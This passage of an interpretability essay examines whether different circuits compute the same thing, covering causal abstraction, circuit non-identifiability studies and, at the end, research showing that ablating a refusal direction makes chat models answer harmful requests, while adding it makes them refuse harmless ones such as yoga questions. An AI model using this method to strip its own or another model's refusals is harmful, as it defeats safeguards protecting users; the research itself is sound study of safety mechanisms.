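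This mistake is easy to make with networks because "the model refuses" is a coarse description and a list of head numbers is a fine one. If we describe the behaviour more finely, the two sets do different things, because the word set might trigger a refusal when someone asks about bath bombs and the intent set wouldn't. Both sets fit the same description if we describe the components more coarsely, as "detectors that write the refusal signal".

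McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, object to the coarser description. If we define a brain area purely by its function, an artificial network could have one too. Mental states would then match brain areas, but only because brain areas had themselves become multiply realizable. Likewise, "detector that writes the refusal signal" describes a function that the word set and the intent set still perform in different ways.

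McGrath and Russin also hold that studying one realizer can be useful despite multiple realization. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can learn from an ordinary set that the identical pieces in the front row probably move alike, even though people can also play chess with coconuts. Studying the word set can similarly teach us about refusal, provided we check which lessons apply to other realizers.

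In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma for defenders of multiple realization. If two realizers differ only in ways that are irrelevant to how they do their job, they count as one realization. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are an example, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. But if the realizers differ in ways that matter to how they do the job, they have little in common, and the only laws true of both are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

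A second copy of the word set, made of other heads in the same layers, is a case of the first kind. A transformer adds up its heads' outputs, so a head's number within its layer matters no more than a corkscrew's colour. The word set and the intent set differ in a relevant way, but what they have in common is still informative, because everything we learn about the refusal signal applies to both. Shapiro's second objection is stronger against two sets that share no later steps, since we may be able to say only that both make the model refuse.

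Shapiro and Thomas Polger later accepted that some cases of multiple realization are genuine, but set a strict test: the realizers must perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, so that they are "differently the same". In one experiment, researchers rewired ferrets' brains early in development so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see, but worse than normal ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the function was the same, and the case fails their test. By this standard, a backup that restores only some of a model's refusals is not a second realization of refusal.

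Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a system keeps working although its parts have changed. That is a serious problem here, since robustness is a large part of why backups matter. It seems better to report how much of the function each set of components performs, and on which prompts, than to require a yes-or-no answer.

### Duplication and degeneracy

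Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described it in 2001 in systems ranging from the genetic code to populations. In the genetic code, for example, different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. In duplication, the elements are the same. In the imaginary model, the word set and its copy are duplicates, while the word set and the intent set are degenerate.

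If someone deletes the word set, its copy keeps the model refusing. But a misspelling that gets past the word set will also get past the copy, whereas the intent set may still catch the request. Two copies of one computation therefore count as two when we count the sets an attacker must remove, but as one when we count the ways the model can recognise harm. Only the second count is relevant to multiple realization, which requires a difference in kind.

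Ablation alone can't distinguish duplicates from degenerate sets, since in both cases the model refuses until both sets are ablated. Telling them apart requires looking for inputs on which the two sets behave differently, or examining how each set works. The OR gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues found in GPT-2 might join either kind, since heads with the same role can work in different ways.

### A direction and the neurons that carry it

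The two sets compared so far were competing explanations at one level of description, but a refusal direction and the neurons that write to it are at different levels. Suppose that three neurons add 2, 3 and 1 units to the strength of the direction, nothing else adds to it, and the model refuses if the total is at least 4. The direction's strength is the sum of what the neurons add, so the stream contains 6 units of refusal signal. Counting the neurons as one sufficient cause and the direction as another makes refusal look overdetermined because it counts those 6 units twice.

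Kim's exclusion argument is about the same kind of double counting. When someone in pain winces, their brain state is enough to cause the wince. If the pain is distinct from the brain state, then either the pain doesn't cause the wince, or every such wince has two sufficient causes. Kim thought such constant overdetermination implausible, and concluded that pain can cause something only if it is identical to its physical realizer.

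Some philosophers accept the identity. Others reply that the overdetermination is harmless because the two causes aren't independent. Two people who each throw a rock could have acted separately, but a brain state that realizes pain can't occur without the pain. This reply fits the direction and the neurons. Removing the three neurons takes the direction's strength to zero, so nothing is left to produce the refusal, whereas a model with two separate circuits would still refuse after losing one.

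A third reply is that causes should be proportional to their effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) repeats Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, the model would still have refused if the neurons had added 1, 3 and 2 units, or any other amounts with a sum of at least 4. "The strength was at least 4" therefore describes what the refusal depended on better than the exact pattern does, although someone who wants to edit the neurons' weights still needs the details.

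The multiple realization in this example is between patterns of neural activity. The patterns 2, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 2 both give a strength of exactly 6. Ken Aizawa calls such cases compensatory differences, because a change in one part makes up for a change in another. He uses them against Shapiro's dilemma, since the parts realize exactly the same thing each time. Temperature is similar, because many arrangements of molecules in a gas have the same average energy.

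In real networks, however, attention heads also write to the direction, and neurons write to other directions too. If researchers measure the direction several layers later, the neurons are an earlier step in a causal chain. To check whether the neurons have a separate route to refusal, researchers can remove the direction from the residual stream after the neurons have acted. There is a case for a second mechanism only if the model still refuses, because something other than that direction is then carrying the signal.

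Both descriptions can be correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare networks to organisms, where one can explain a neuron's firing by the opening and closing of ion channels and still accept that the neuron is part of a larger mechanism. In their view, the best level of description depends on what researchers want to predict or control. That seems right about levels, but it leaves open how many competing descriptions there are at any one level.

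### Same algorithm, different parts

Causal abstraction gives researchers a way to test whether two sets do the job in the same way. They begin with an algorithm that the network might be running. For each variable in the algorithm, they choose a group of components and specify which activations stand for which values. They ignore the remaining components. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count the algorithm as an abstraction of the network if the two always agree under matching interventions:

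translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

The usual intervention is an interchange, which replaces activations on a base input with those from a source input, as in noising and denoising. Researchers make the matching swap in the algorithm, then compare the outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps on which the outputs agree. Large models seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers look for a high score.

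Suppose two disjoint sets of components in a model cause refusals of exactly the same requests. One set separately represents whether a request mentions something dangerous (D) and whether it asks for instructions (I), and causes a refusal if both are true. The other represents only whether to refuse the request as a whole (V). The base input is "Explain how to make a model" and the source input is "Who invented the bomb?" The model answers both.

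| Variable swapped | Value in base | Value in source | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, in the algorithm with two checks | 0 | 1 | refuses, because I is already 1 |
| V, in the algorithm with one verdict | 0 | 0 | answers |

Under the algorithm with two checks, we should see a refusal that neither prompt would produce alone. If some components in the first set behave like D and none in the second set do, the sets run different algorithms, even though ordinary use would never reveal the difference.

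The choice of algorithm also states the level of detail at which the two sets are compared, so "the same mechanism" means "the same at the level of this algorithm". Both sets implement "reach a verdict, then refuse if it is positive", as long as the first set combines its two checks into a verdict somewhere, but only the first set implements the version with two checks.

Redundancy can spoil this test just as it spoils noising. If we swap values in only one of two active sets, the other keeps the model refusing, and the result counts against the algorithm even if both sets implement it perfectly. We can test each set separately by ablating the other first. We can also swap the matching components in both sets together and treat them as one variable, with the value 1 when both are on and 0 when both are off. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow some combinations of activations to have no matching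 value, so the states in which the sets disagree don't need one. But swapping both sets together tests only the pair, and doesn't show that either set could run the algorithm alone.

### When every network runs every algorithm

Whether different components count as the same mechanism depends on how freely researchers may match activations to variables. Matching variables to individual neurons is often too strict, because networks spread information over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation space, so that a variable can correspond to a direction. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and must detect when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the activation space.

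*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers mappings more complicated than rotations. It proves that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and, for each possible output, have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

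Roughly, the proof works because a layer that keeps all inputs distinct has enough information to identify the input. An unrestricted mapping can use this information to compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then select an activation that makes the network produce that output, so the mapping performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

Experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used neural networks as flexible mappings between an algorithm for indirect object identification and Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. The mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

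Flexible mappings can also hide differences between layers that help locate a variable. In the task with pairs of objects, the third layer matched the algorithm much less well than earlier layers did under rotations, which suggests that the relevant variables are easier to find early in the network. With flexible mappings, every layer matched the algorithm almost perfectly.

Philosophers had met this problem before. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton (a simple kind of program), because one can label the object's successive states with the program's states. John Searle made a similar claim about a wall in 1992, and *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes the general version, that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. David Chalmers replied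 that to run a program, an object must have parts that correspond to the program's parts, with the same causal relations between them. He also required that the object would have behaved correctly in situations that didn't occur.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the new theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument, because the triviality returns even though causal abstraction already requires the right behaviour under interventions. They still say that the network implements the algorithm in such cases, since the mapping lets one control the network as the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. For refusal, this has much the same effect as a restriction, because a mapping that could make an untrained network "refuse" is no evidence that two sets share a mechanism.

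### How well restrictions on the mapping work

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the fit of linear mappings tracked the largest model's learning fairly closely, whereas an eight-layer mapping fitted almost perfectly from the start of training. But they know of no principled reason to require linearity, and some networks store information non-linearly.

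Linear mappings can also find features that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a mapping to make a language model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman. English has no such rule, but the model has one direction that separates the genders and another that controls the verb.

A simplified version shows how the trick works. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model write a plural verb when n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n starts at −1. The mapping replaces g and n with two new coordinates:

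u = g

v = n − g

Suppose a sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 0, and we replace its u with 1, the value from a sentence about a woman. Translating back gives n = u + v = 1 + 0 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb, but this connection comes from the mapping.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions. In this example, swapping along any single rotated direction can raise n by at most half the distance between the genders, which takes it from −1 to 0. If the genders were further apart, a rotation would be enough to raise n above 0.

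Their second example is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed the feature. To add 27 and 64, one carries a 1 into the tens column. A mapping identified a two-dimensional part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that seemed to represent the carried 1, since changing it could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But removing that part only reduced the model's addition accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random parts of the same size.

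Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could also explain such a small drop, and they rely partly on a second check that doesn't involve removal. With a genuine feature, ordinary prompts already lie in the region of activation space that produces their output, so prompts with singular subjects lie where the model writes singular verbs. In their parasite features, the direction that separates the prompts is at right angles to the direction that changes the output.

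In a model that refuses harmful requests, a direction may separate harmful from harmless requests without affecting the model's decision to refuse. If a linear mapping relates this direction to the refusal direction, researchers could mistake it for a second harm detector. Ablating it would leave refusal intact, which they might then wrongly attribute to the first detector compensating for the loss.

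Testing a mapping on new kinds of input offers some protection. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names, and it failed on another. Geiger, Harding and Icard make such generalization the main test of whether an algorithm explains a network's behaviour, because the point of finding the algorithm is to predict what the network will do next. They cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how models handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

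The test has limits, since some flexible mappings generalized to new examples of the same kind, even on untrained networks. A claim that two sets of components produce refusals by the same algorithm would therefore need a mapping that works on types of harmful request it wasn't trained on. The same search for a mapping should also fail on a copy of the model with random weights.

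## Whether different circuits for one task compute the same thing

If circuits that share few connections usually carry out the same computation, many published circuits for one task could describe a single mechanism.

### Networks small enough to search completely

Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, so a researcher who finds two can't tell how many more there are. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by training multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they tested the two usual strategies: finding a circuit and then working out its algorithm, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

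Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced a network's outputs without error, one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics for cases in which the data are not enough to determine which of several models is true.

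Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden neurons. One is on if at least one input is 1, the other is on if both are, and the output is on if the first neuron is on and the second is off. The first neuron computes OR if "on" means 1 and NOR if "on" means 0, and the rest of the description has to change to match. With two ways to read each hidden neuron, this circuit has four descriptions, and a circuit with ten hidden neurons would have 1,024. They all predict the same results for every intervention, so they hardly describe rival mechanisms.

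A count of circuits can mislead in the same way. If one pathway alone produces the behaviour and ten other neurons have no effect, a circuit can combine the pathway with any selection of those ten, which gives 1,024 circuits that reproduce the behaviour. Requiring circuits to have no unnecessary parts eliminates these duplicates but keeps real alternatives, such as the two inputs to an OR gate. It is more troubling when several algorithms fit one network, because their intermediate steps can differ. But whether several fit also depends on how freely researchers may match activations to variables.

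*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, examines when alternative circuits arise in small perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks with varied architectures and training methods. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks had only a weak association with uniqueness, so a developer probably can't obtain a single circuit just by penalising large weights. Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits rose.

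### Phantom specialization

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. In their main task, copying, the model reads a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

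Most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency bands came from running the search again on new examples, not from the frequency of the words. Overlap, meaning shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit, averaged 0.37 between bands in the largest model, and repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 0.39. The circuits had looked specialised because overlap between bands was lower in the largest model than in the smallest, where it averaged 0.76, and because circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models.

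The team then ran each circuit on words from the other bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 88 to 96 per cent on a circuit's own band and 86 to 95 per cent on the others. The circuits differ in structure, but each works about as well on the other bands' words, a mismatch the team call phantom specialization. The one substantial exception was in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands got 92 per cent right on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 72 per cent right on rare ones. The team attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of what the common-word circuits use.

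The circuits also have a common core, but how well it performs depends on how one defines "common". In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections present in at least three of the five closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. A strict intersection does badly because it drops any useful connection that even one search misses. If each search independently keeps a useful connection with probability 0.8, the connection will survive all five searches only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), but at least three of them 94 per cent of the time.

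Much of the core is a known copying mechanism. Some attention heads record which word came before each position, and others, called induction heads, use that record to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Connections found in only one condition often came from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. Around nine in ten of these connections appeared in only one of three searches on the same band.

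One of the paper's most prominent results is harder to interpret. When the team added each band's "specific" connections to the strict core, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band itself. But the reported gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the team also found that connections unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added connections presumably include many that several bands share, in which case some of the transfer results simply from that overlap. Parts can also transfer well without carrying information about the task, as with the twelve neurons that Yavuz zeroed on capital-city questions. The transfer of whole circuits is better evidence, since a whole circuit has to produce the right word.

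The team also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as in swaps within a band. This shows that the models represent the answer in the same format across bands. It is weaker evidence about how they find the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer.

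#### A task with two known routes

To check that the test could detect a difference between mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with a known difference. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a table memorised during training.

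Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised rule, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The team then ran their usual analysis on these six models:

| Comparison | Overlap | Does one circuit do the other's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for the same rule | 0.79 | Yes, with 99.9 per cent of the accuracy |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | No, accuracy is 58 per cent, near guessing |

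Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance. The method can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that differ as much as copying and recall. It might miss a subtler difference, such as one between two ways of copying. Nobody has tried it on alternative mechanisms that arose naturally in a pretrained model.

#### What counts as keeping a circuit

Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. Across the five models, the difference ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a circuit look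 nearly complete by restoring connections the circuit lacks, and alternative circuits that use the same heads will look identical under it.

The team distinguish three reasons why circuits may vary: the search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may fit equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results support the first two, and they concede that establishing the third would require deliberately ablating several circuits. Removing a circuit from the network reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than 0.5% for the rest. Unless the corrupted values inserted in the circuit's place disrupt whatever remains, the rest of the network can't copy by itself, which counts against a complete spare circuit. The redundancy seems to lie in interchangeable connections around a shared core.

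In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed between bands and transferred well, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

### One model, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analyst's choices while keeping the same model, GPT-2 small, and the same task, indirect object identification. The choices were the search method, the kind of ablation, the source of corrupted values, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed used to select the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

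The purpose was to test whether such circuits could serve as legal evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale argues that such evidence is worth filing only if a second competent analyst would file something compatible. A fixed program therefore turned each circuit into a short statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale's criterion is

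share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated disagreement. Even at the loosest tolerance, 20 per cent, one statement would have to account for 80 per cent of the analyses. The most common one, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41 per cent. The next, "late layers, sparse", accounted for 28 per cent. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73 per cent of the time, a figure that Mahale calls the flip rate.

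No single choice was responsible. Fixing the metric, the most influential one, still left a flip rate of 59 per cent. Circuit size had a larger effect. It is a result of the analysis and not one of its settings, but Mahale controlled for it by comparing only circuits of equal size:

| Comparison | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
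| Equal sizes | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal sizes, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal sizes, the discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones, but not enough to meet the criterion. The first row pools all sizes, which makes the discovered circuits seem less consistent than random ones. Mahale explains that a random circuit of 1,000 connections or more touches every component in the network, so it can produce only one statement, and this makes the random circuits look consistent.

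The 27 per cent flip rate averages two very different groups of circuits. All 2,692 discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which has to be "early layers, distributed" because no other statement occurred that often. At each smaller size, the flip rate was between 34 and 58 per cent. The statement is therefore stable only for circuits so large that they barely narrow down the location. The contradiction between "early" and "late" is also largely between large circuits and small ones.

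### Whether Mahale's circuits are different mechanisms

The statements describe location, so two analysts could make different statements about the same computation. Mahale treats phantom specialization as the strongest objection to the study and answers it with two measurements. The median pair of circuits shares only 4 per cent of its connections, and the circuits do not tend to get the same examples right.

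The median overlap of 4 per cent is less striking than it looks, because the circuits' sizes alone would keep it close to that. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.1 per cent with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger one contains all of it. From Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47 per cent of all pairs differ in size by a factor of at least 25, so none of those pairs could have an overlap above 4 per cent, whichever connections they contained.

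For agreement on examples, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit was right. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

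A simpler explanation for the small circuits is that they couldn't do the task. Accuracy was about 51 per cent at the smallest size, roughly what guessing between two names would give, and a third of all the circuits had only ten connections. Two circuits that both guess will have a kappa near 0, but since neither performs the task, this doesn't show that they perform it by different mechanisms. The search methods may be partly responsible for the low accuracy. Mahale used methods that estimate the effect of each connection from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these on Pythia models of 160 million parameters or more, circuits as small as those from ACDC got at most 15 per cent of examples right.

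The large circuits are a better test. They reached 95 per cent accuracy, yet kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. If these circuits ran the same computation, they would probably fail on the same difficult examples, so the low kappa is some evidence that their computations differ. But this evidence comes only from the few examples they got wrong, where a slight disturbance from the ablation might change the answer.

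The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is open to a similar doubt. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But two circuits with independent errors would agree on 79 per cent of examples if each were right 88 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), and on 92 per cent if each were right 96 per cent of the time. The raw agreement is therefore no higher than chance would predict, and the two studies conflict much less on this measure than the figures of 93 per cent and 0.015 suggest.

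Chen, Jin and colleagues provide a third case, on the same model and task as Mahale. Their two circuits also overlap by about 4 per cent, but they agree completely because both get every example right. The circuits do share some structure, with 96 connections in common, whereas two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. As the team searched for 20 such circuits, the set of connections common to all of them steadily shrank. They also found a circuit of three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, the search still found another good circuit. The shrinking intersection doesn't by itself show that there are 20 mechanisms, as the Pythia cores demonstrate.

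The two studies can both be right about what they measured. Bayat Makou's team varied the inputs, kept the analysis fixed and studied circuits that mostly worked, while Mahale varied the analysis and included many circuits that didn't work. The studies also used different models and tasks, so copying may have one mechanism in Pythia even if name identification has several in GPT-2.

### What experiment would decide

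More tests of outputs won't settle whether two circuits compute the same thing. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of input-output trials can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

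A decisive experiment would use one model and one task, and would vary both the inputs and the analyst's choices. It would keep only circuits that recover, say, 90 per cent of the model's accuracy, and compare circuits of similar size under the same kind of ablation. Three measurements would then bear on the question:

- Kappa between circuits, next to the kappa of one circuit with itself when different corrupted values fill the rest of the network. If even a single circuit fails on different examples each time, low agreement between two circuits means little.
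- Swaps of an intermediate value. In name identification, the researchers could replace the signal that marks the repeated name with the signal from a sentence in which the other name is repeated. Circuits that share this step should change their answers in the same way.
- Removal of each circuit from the full network and then of both, to see whether the model has two routes that can each do the job.

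If the differences between circuits vanished once the researchers excluded poor circuits, the variety Mahale found would mostly come from the search. If accurate circuits of equal size still responded differently to the swaps, phantom specialization would not explain the differences.

Mahale has registered a plan for a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying experiments. The smaller study will show whether the flip rate is specific to GPT-2. It won't decide between the two accounts, because it uses the same name identification task and the same range of analyses.

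The number of trials such an experiment needs can be estimated in advance. He and colleagues prove that establishing a claim about a mechanism with an error rate of at most α takes, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D

trials, where D is the information that each trial provides, under the best design, to separate the actual network from the nearest one in which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300 trials. For the claim that some small set of heads carries the answer, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the required rate, so halving the gap makes the test four times as expensive. The team certified 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models. These certificates show that a sufficiently small set exists, which is different from showing that there is only one.

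Researchers can check uniqueness directly for very small sets. He and colleagues took five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed, and looked for heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, made the model give that prompt's answer. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads succeeded. In GPT-2 small itself, the smallest successful set had three heads. A narrow enough question, such as which is the smallest set that induces the answer at a fixed success rate, can therefore have a unique answer. When the team raised that rate to 95 per cent, some of the five models needed three heads and others still needed two, though all five did the task almost perfectly.

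### Comparing mechanisms across models

Finding that different heads matter in two models doesn't show that the models compute a task differently, just as finding different connections within one model doesn't show that it computes the task in different ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares which heads matter most for name identification in several models. In GPT-2 small and OLMoE 1B-7B, they are the name movers, which copy the right name to the output. In Pythia 1B they are heads that attend to the previous token, and in OLMo 1B they are heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. All three kinds of head are steps of one circuit in GPT-2. Two models could therefore run the same steps and differ only in which step has the best backup, since ablation makes a step look unimportant when other heads can compensate for it.

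Networks that appear to use different algorithms can turn out to share one under a better description. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) converge on one algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures, random seeds and training settings. Researchers had previously interpreted these networks as using different algorithms.

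Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They define interpretive equivalence as holding between two interpretations when every network that implements one also implements the other. This is partly a response to Méloux's result. If one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation many circuits, comparing one circuit with another is ill-defined, so Sun and Toneva compare whole families of implementations.

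Their test, called Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task. These variants should still run the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat this n times in both directions, and count the number of times, s, that the model's own variant is closer.

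The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, and s is the number in which a model's own variant is closer. If the algorithms are the same, the variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about 10 and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 20 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are. On name identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 between families, 0.73 within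 one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit across Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. If the result holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to a model 17 times larger.

The evidence from real models is less convincing than the calibration. Models in one family share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Two pairs from different families also resembled each other more than expected: Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Making the variants also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so the test does not avoid the problem of choosing among circuits.

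In the theory behind the test, Sun and Toneva prove that very different activations imply different interpretations, provided that small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in the activations. But similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only to the extent that the implementations of each interpretation resemble one another. The guarantee is therefore empty for an interpretation as vague as "gives the right answer", which very different circuits can implement.

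In principle, one could apply the same comparison to two circuits in one model by running each with everything else ablated. The variants would come from changing parts that neither circuit uses. Both circuits would share an architecture, training data and weights, which would remove the main confound in comparing families. However, the ablation would alter the activations that the test compares.

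## Refusal as directions in activation space

Researchers studying the internal mechanisms of refusal often look for directions in the residual stream instead of circuits. If every refusal depended on one direction, it would matter much less how many heads and neurons write to it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

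### The single direction

The team averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless requests, then took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, and chose the vector that worked best in two tests. In the removal test, they set the activations' component along the vector to zero, and models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. In the addition test, they added the vector while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused those too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

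Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Strictly, removing the direction shows that it is a disabling set, and adding it shows that it is an inducing set, which is not the same as a sufficient set.

Neither test shows that the direction is unique, because the team kept the best candidate without checking how many others would also have passed. If removing the direction stops a refusal, then no separate route was enough to produce that refusal by itself, but a second direction could also have been necessary.

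Refusal also depended on the direction more in some conditions than in others. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of requests in a standard test when the direction was removed and there was no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). With the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the figure was 22.6 per cent. For the 70B model the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent. Something other than this direction presumably kept the Llama models refusing when the system prompt was present. The Qwen models behaved much the same with and without a system prompt.

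### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions without averaging activations. They trained vectors to pass the removal and addition tests while leaving the model's responses to harmless requests as they were. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of vectors that pass. Each region is a cone, built from N vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another. It contains every combination

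r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though this happened more slowly in larger models.

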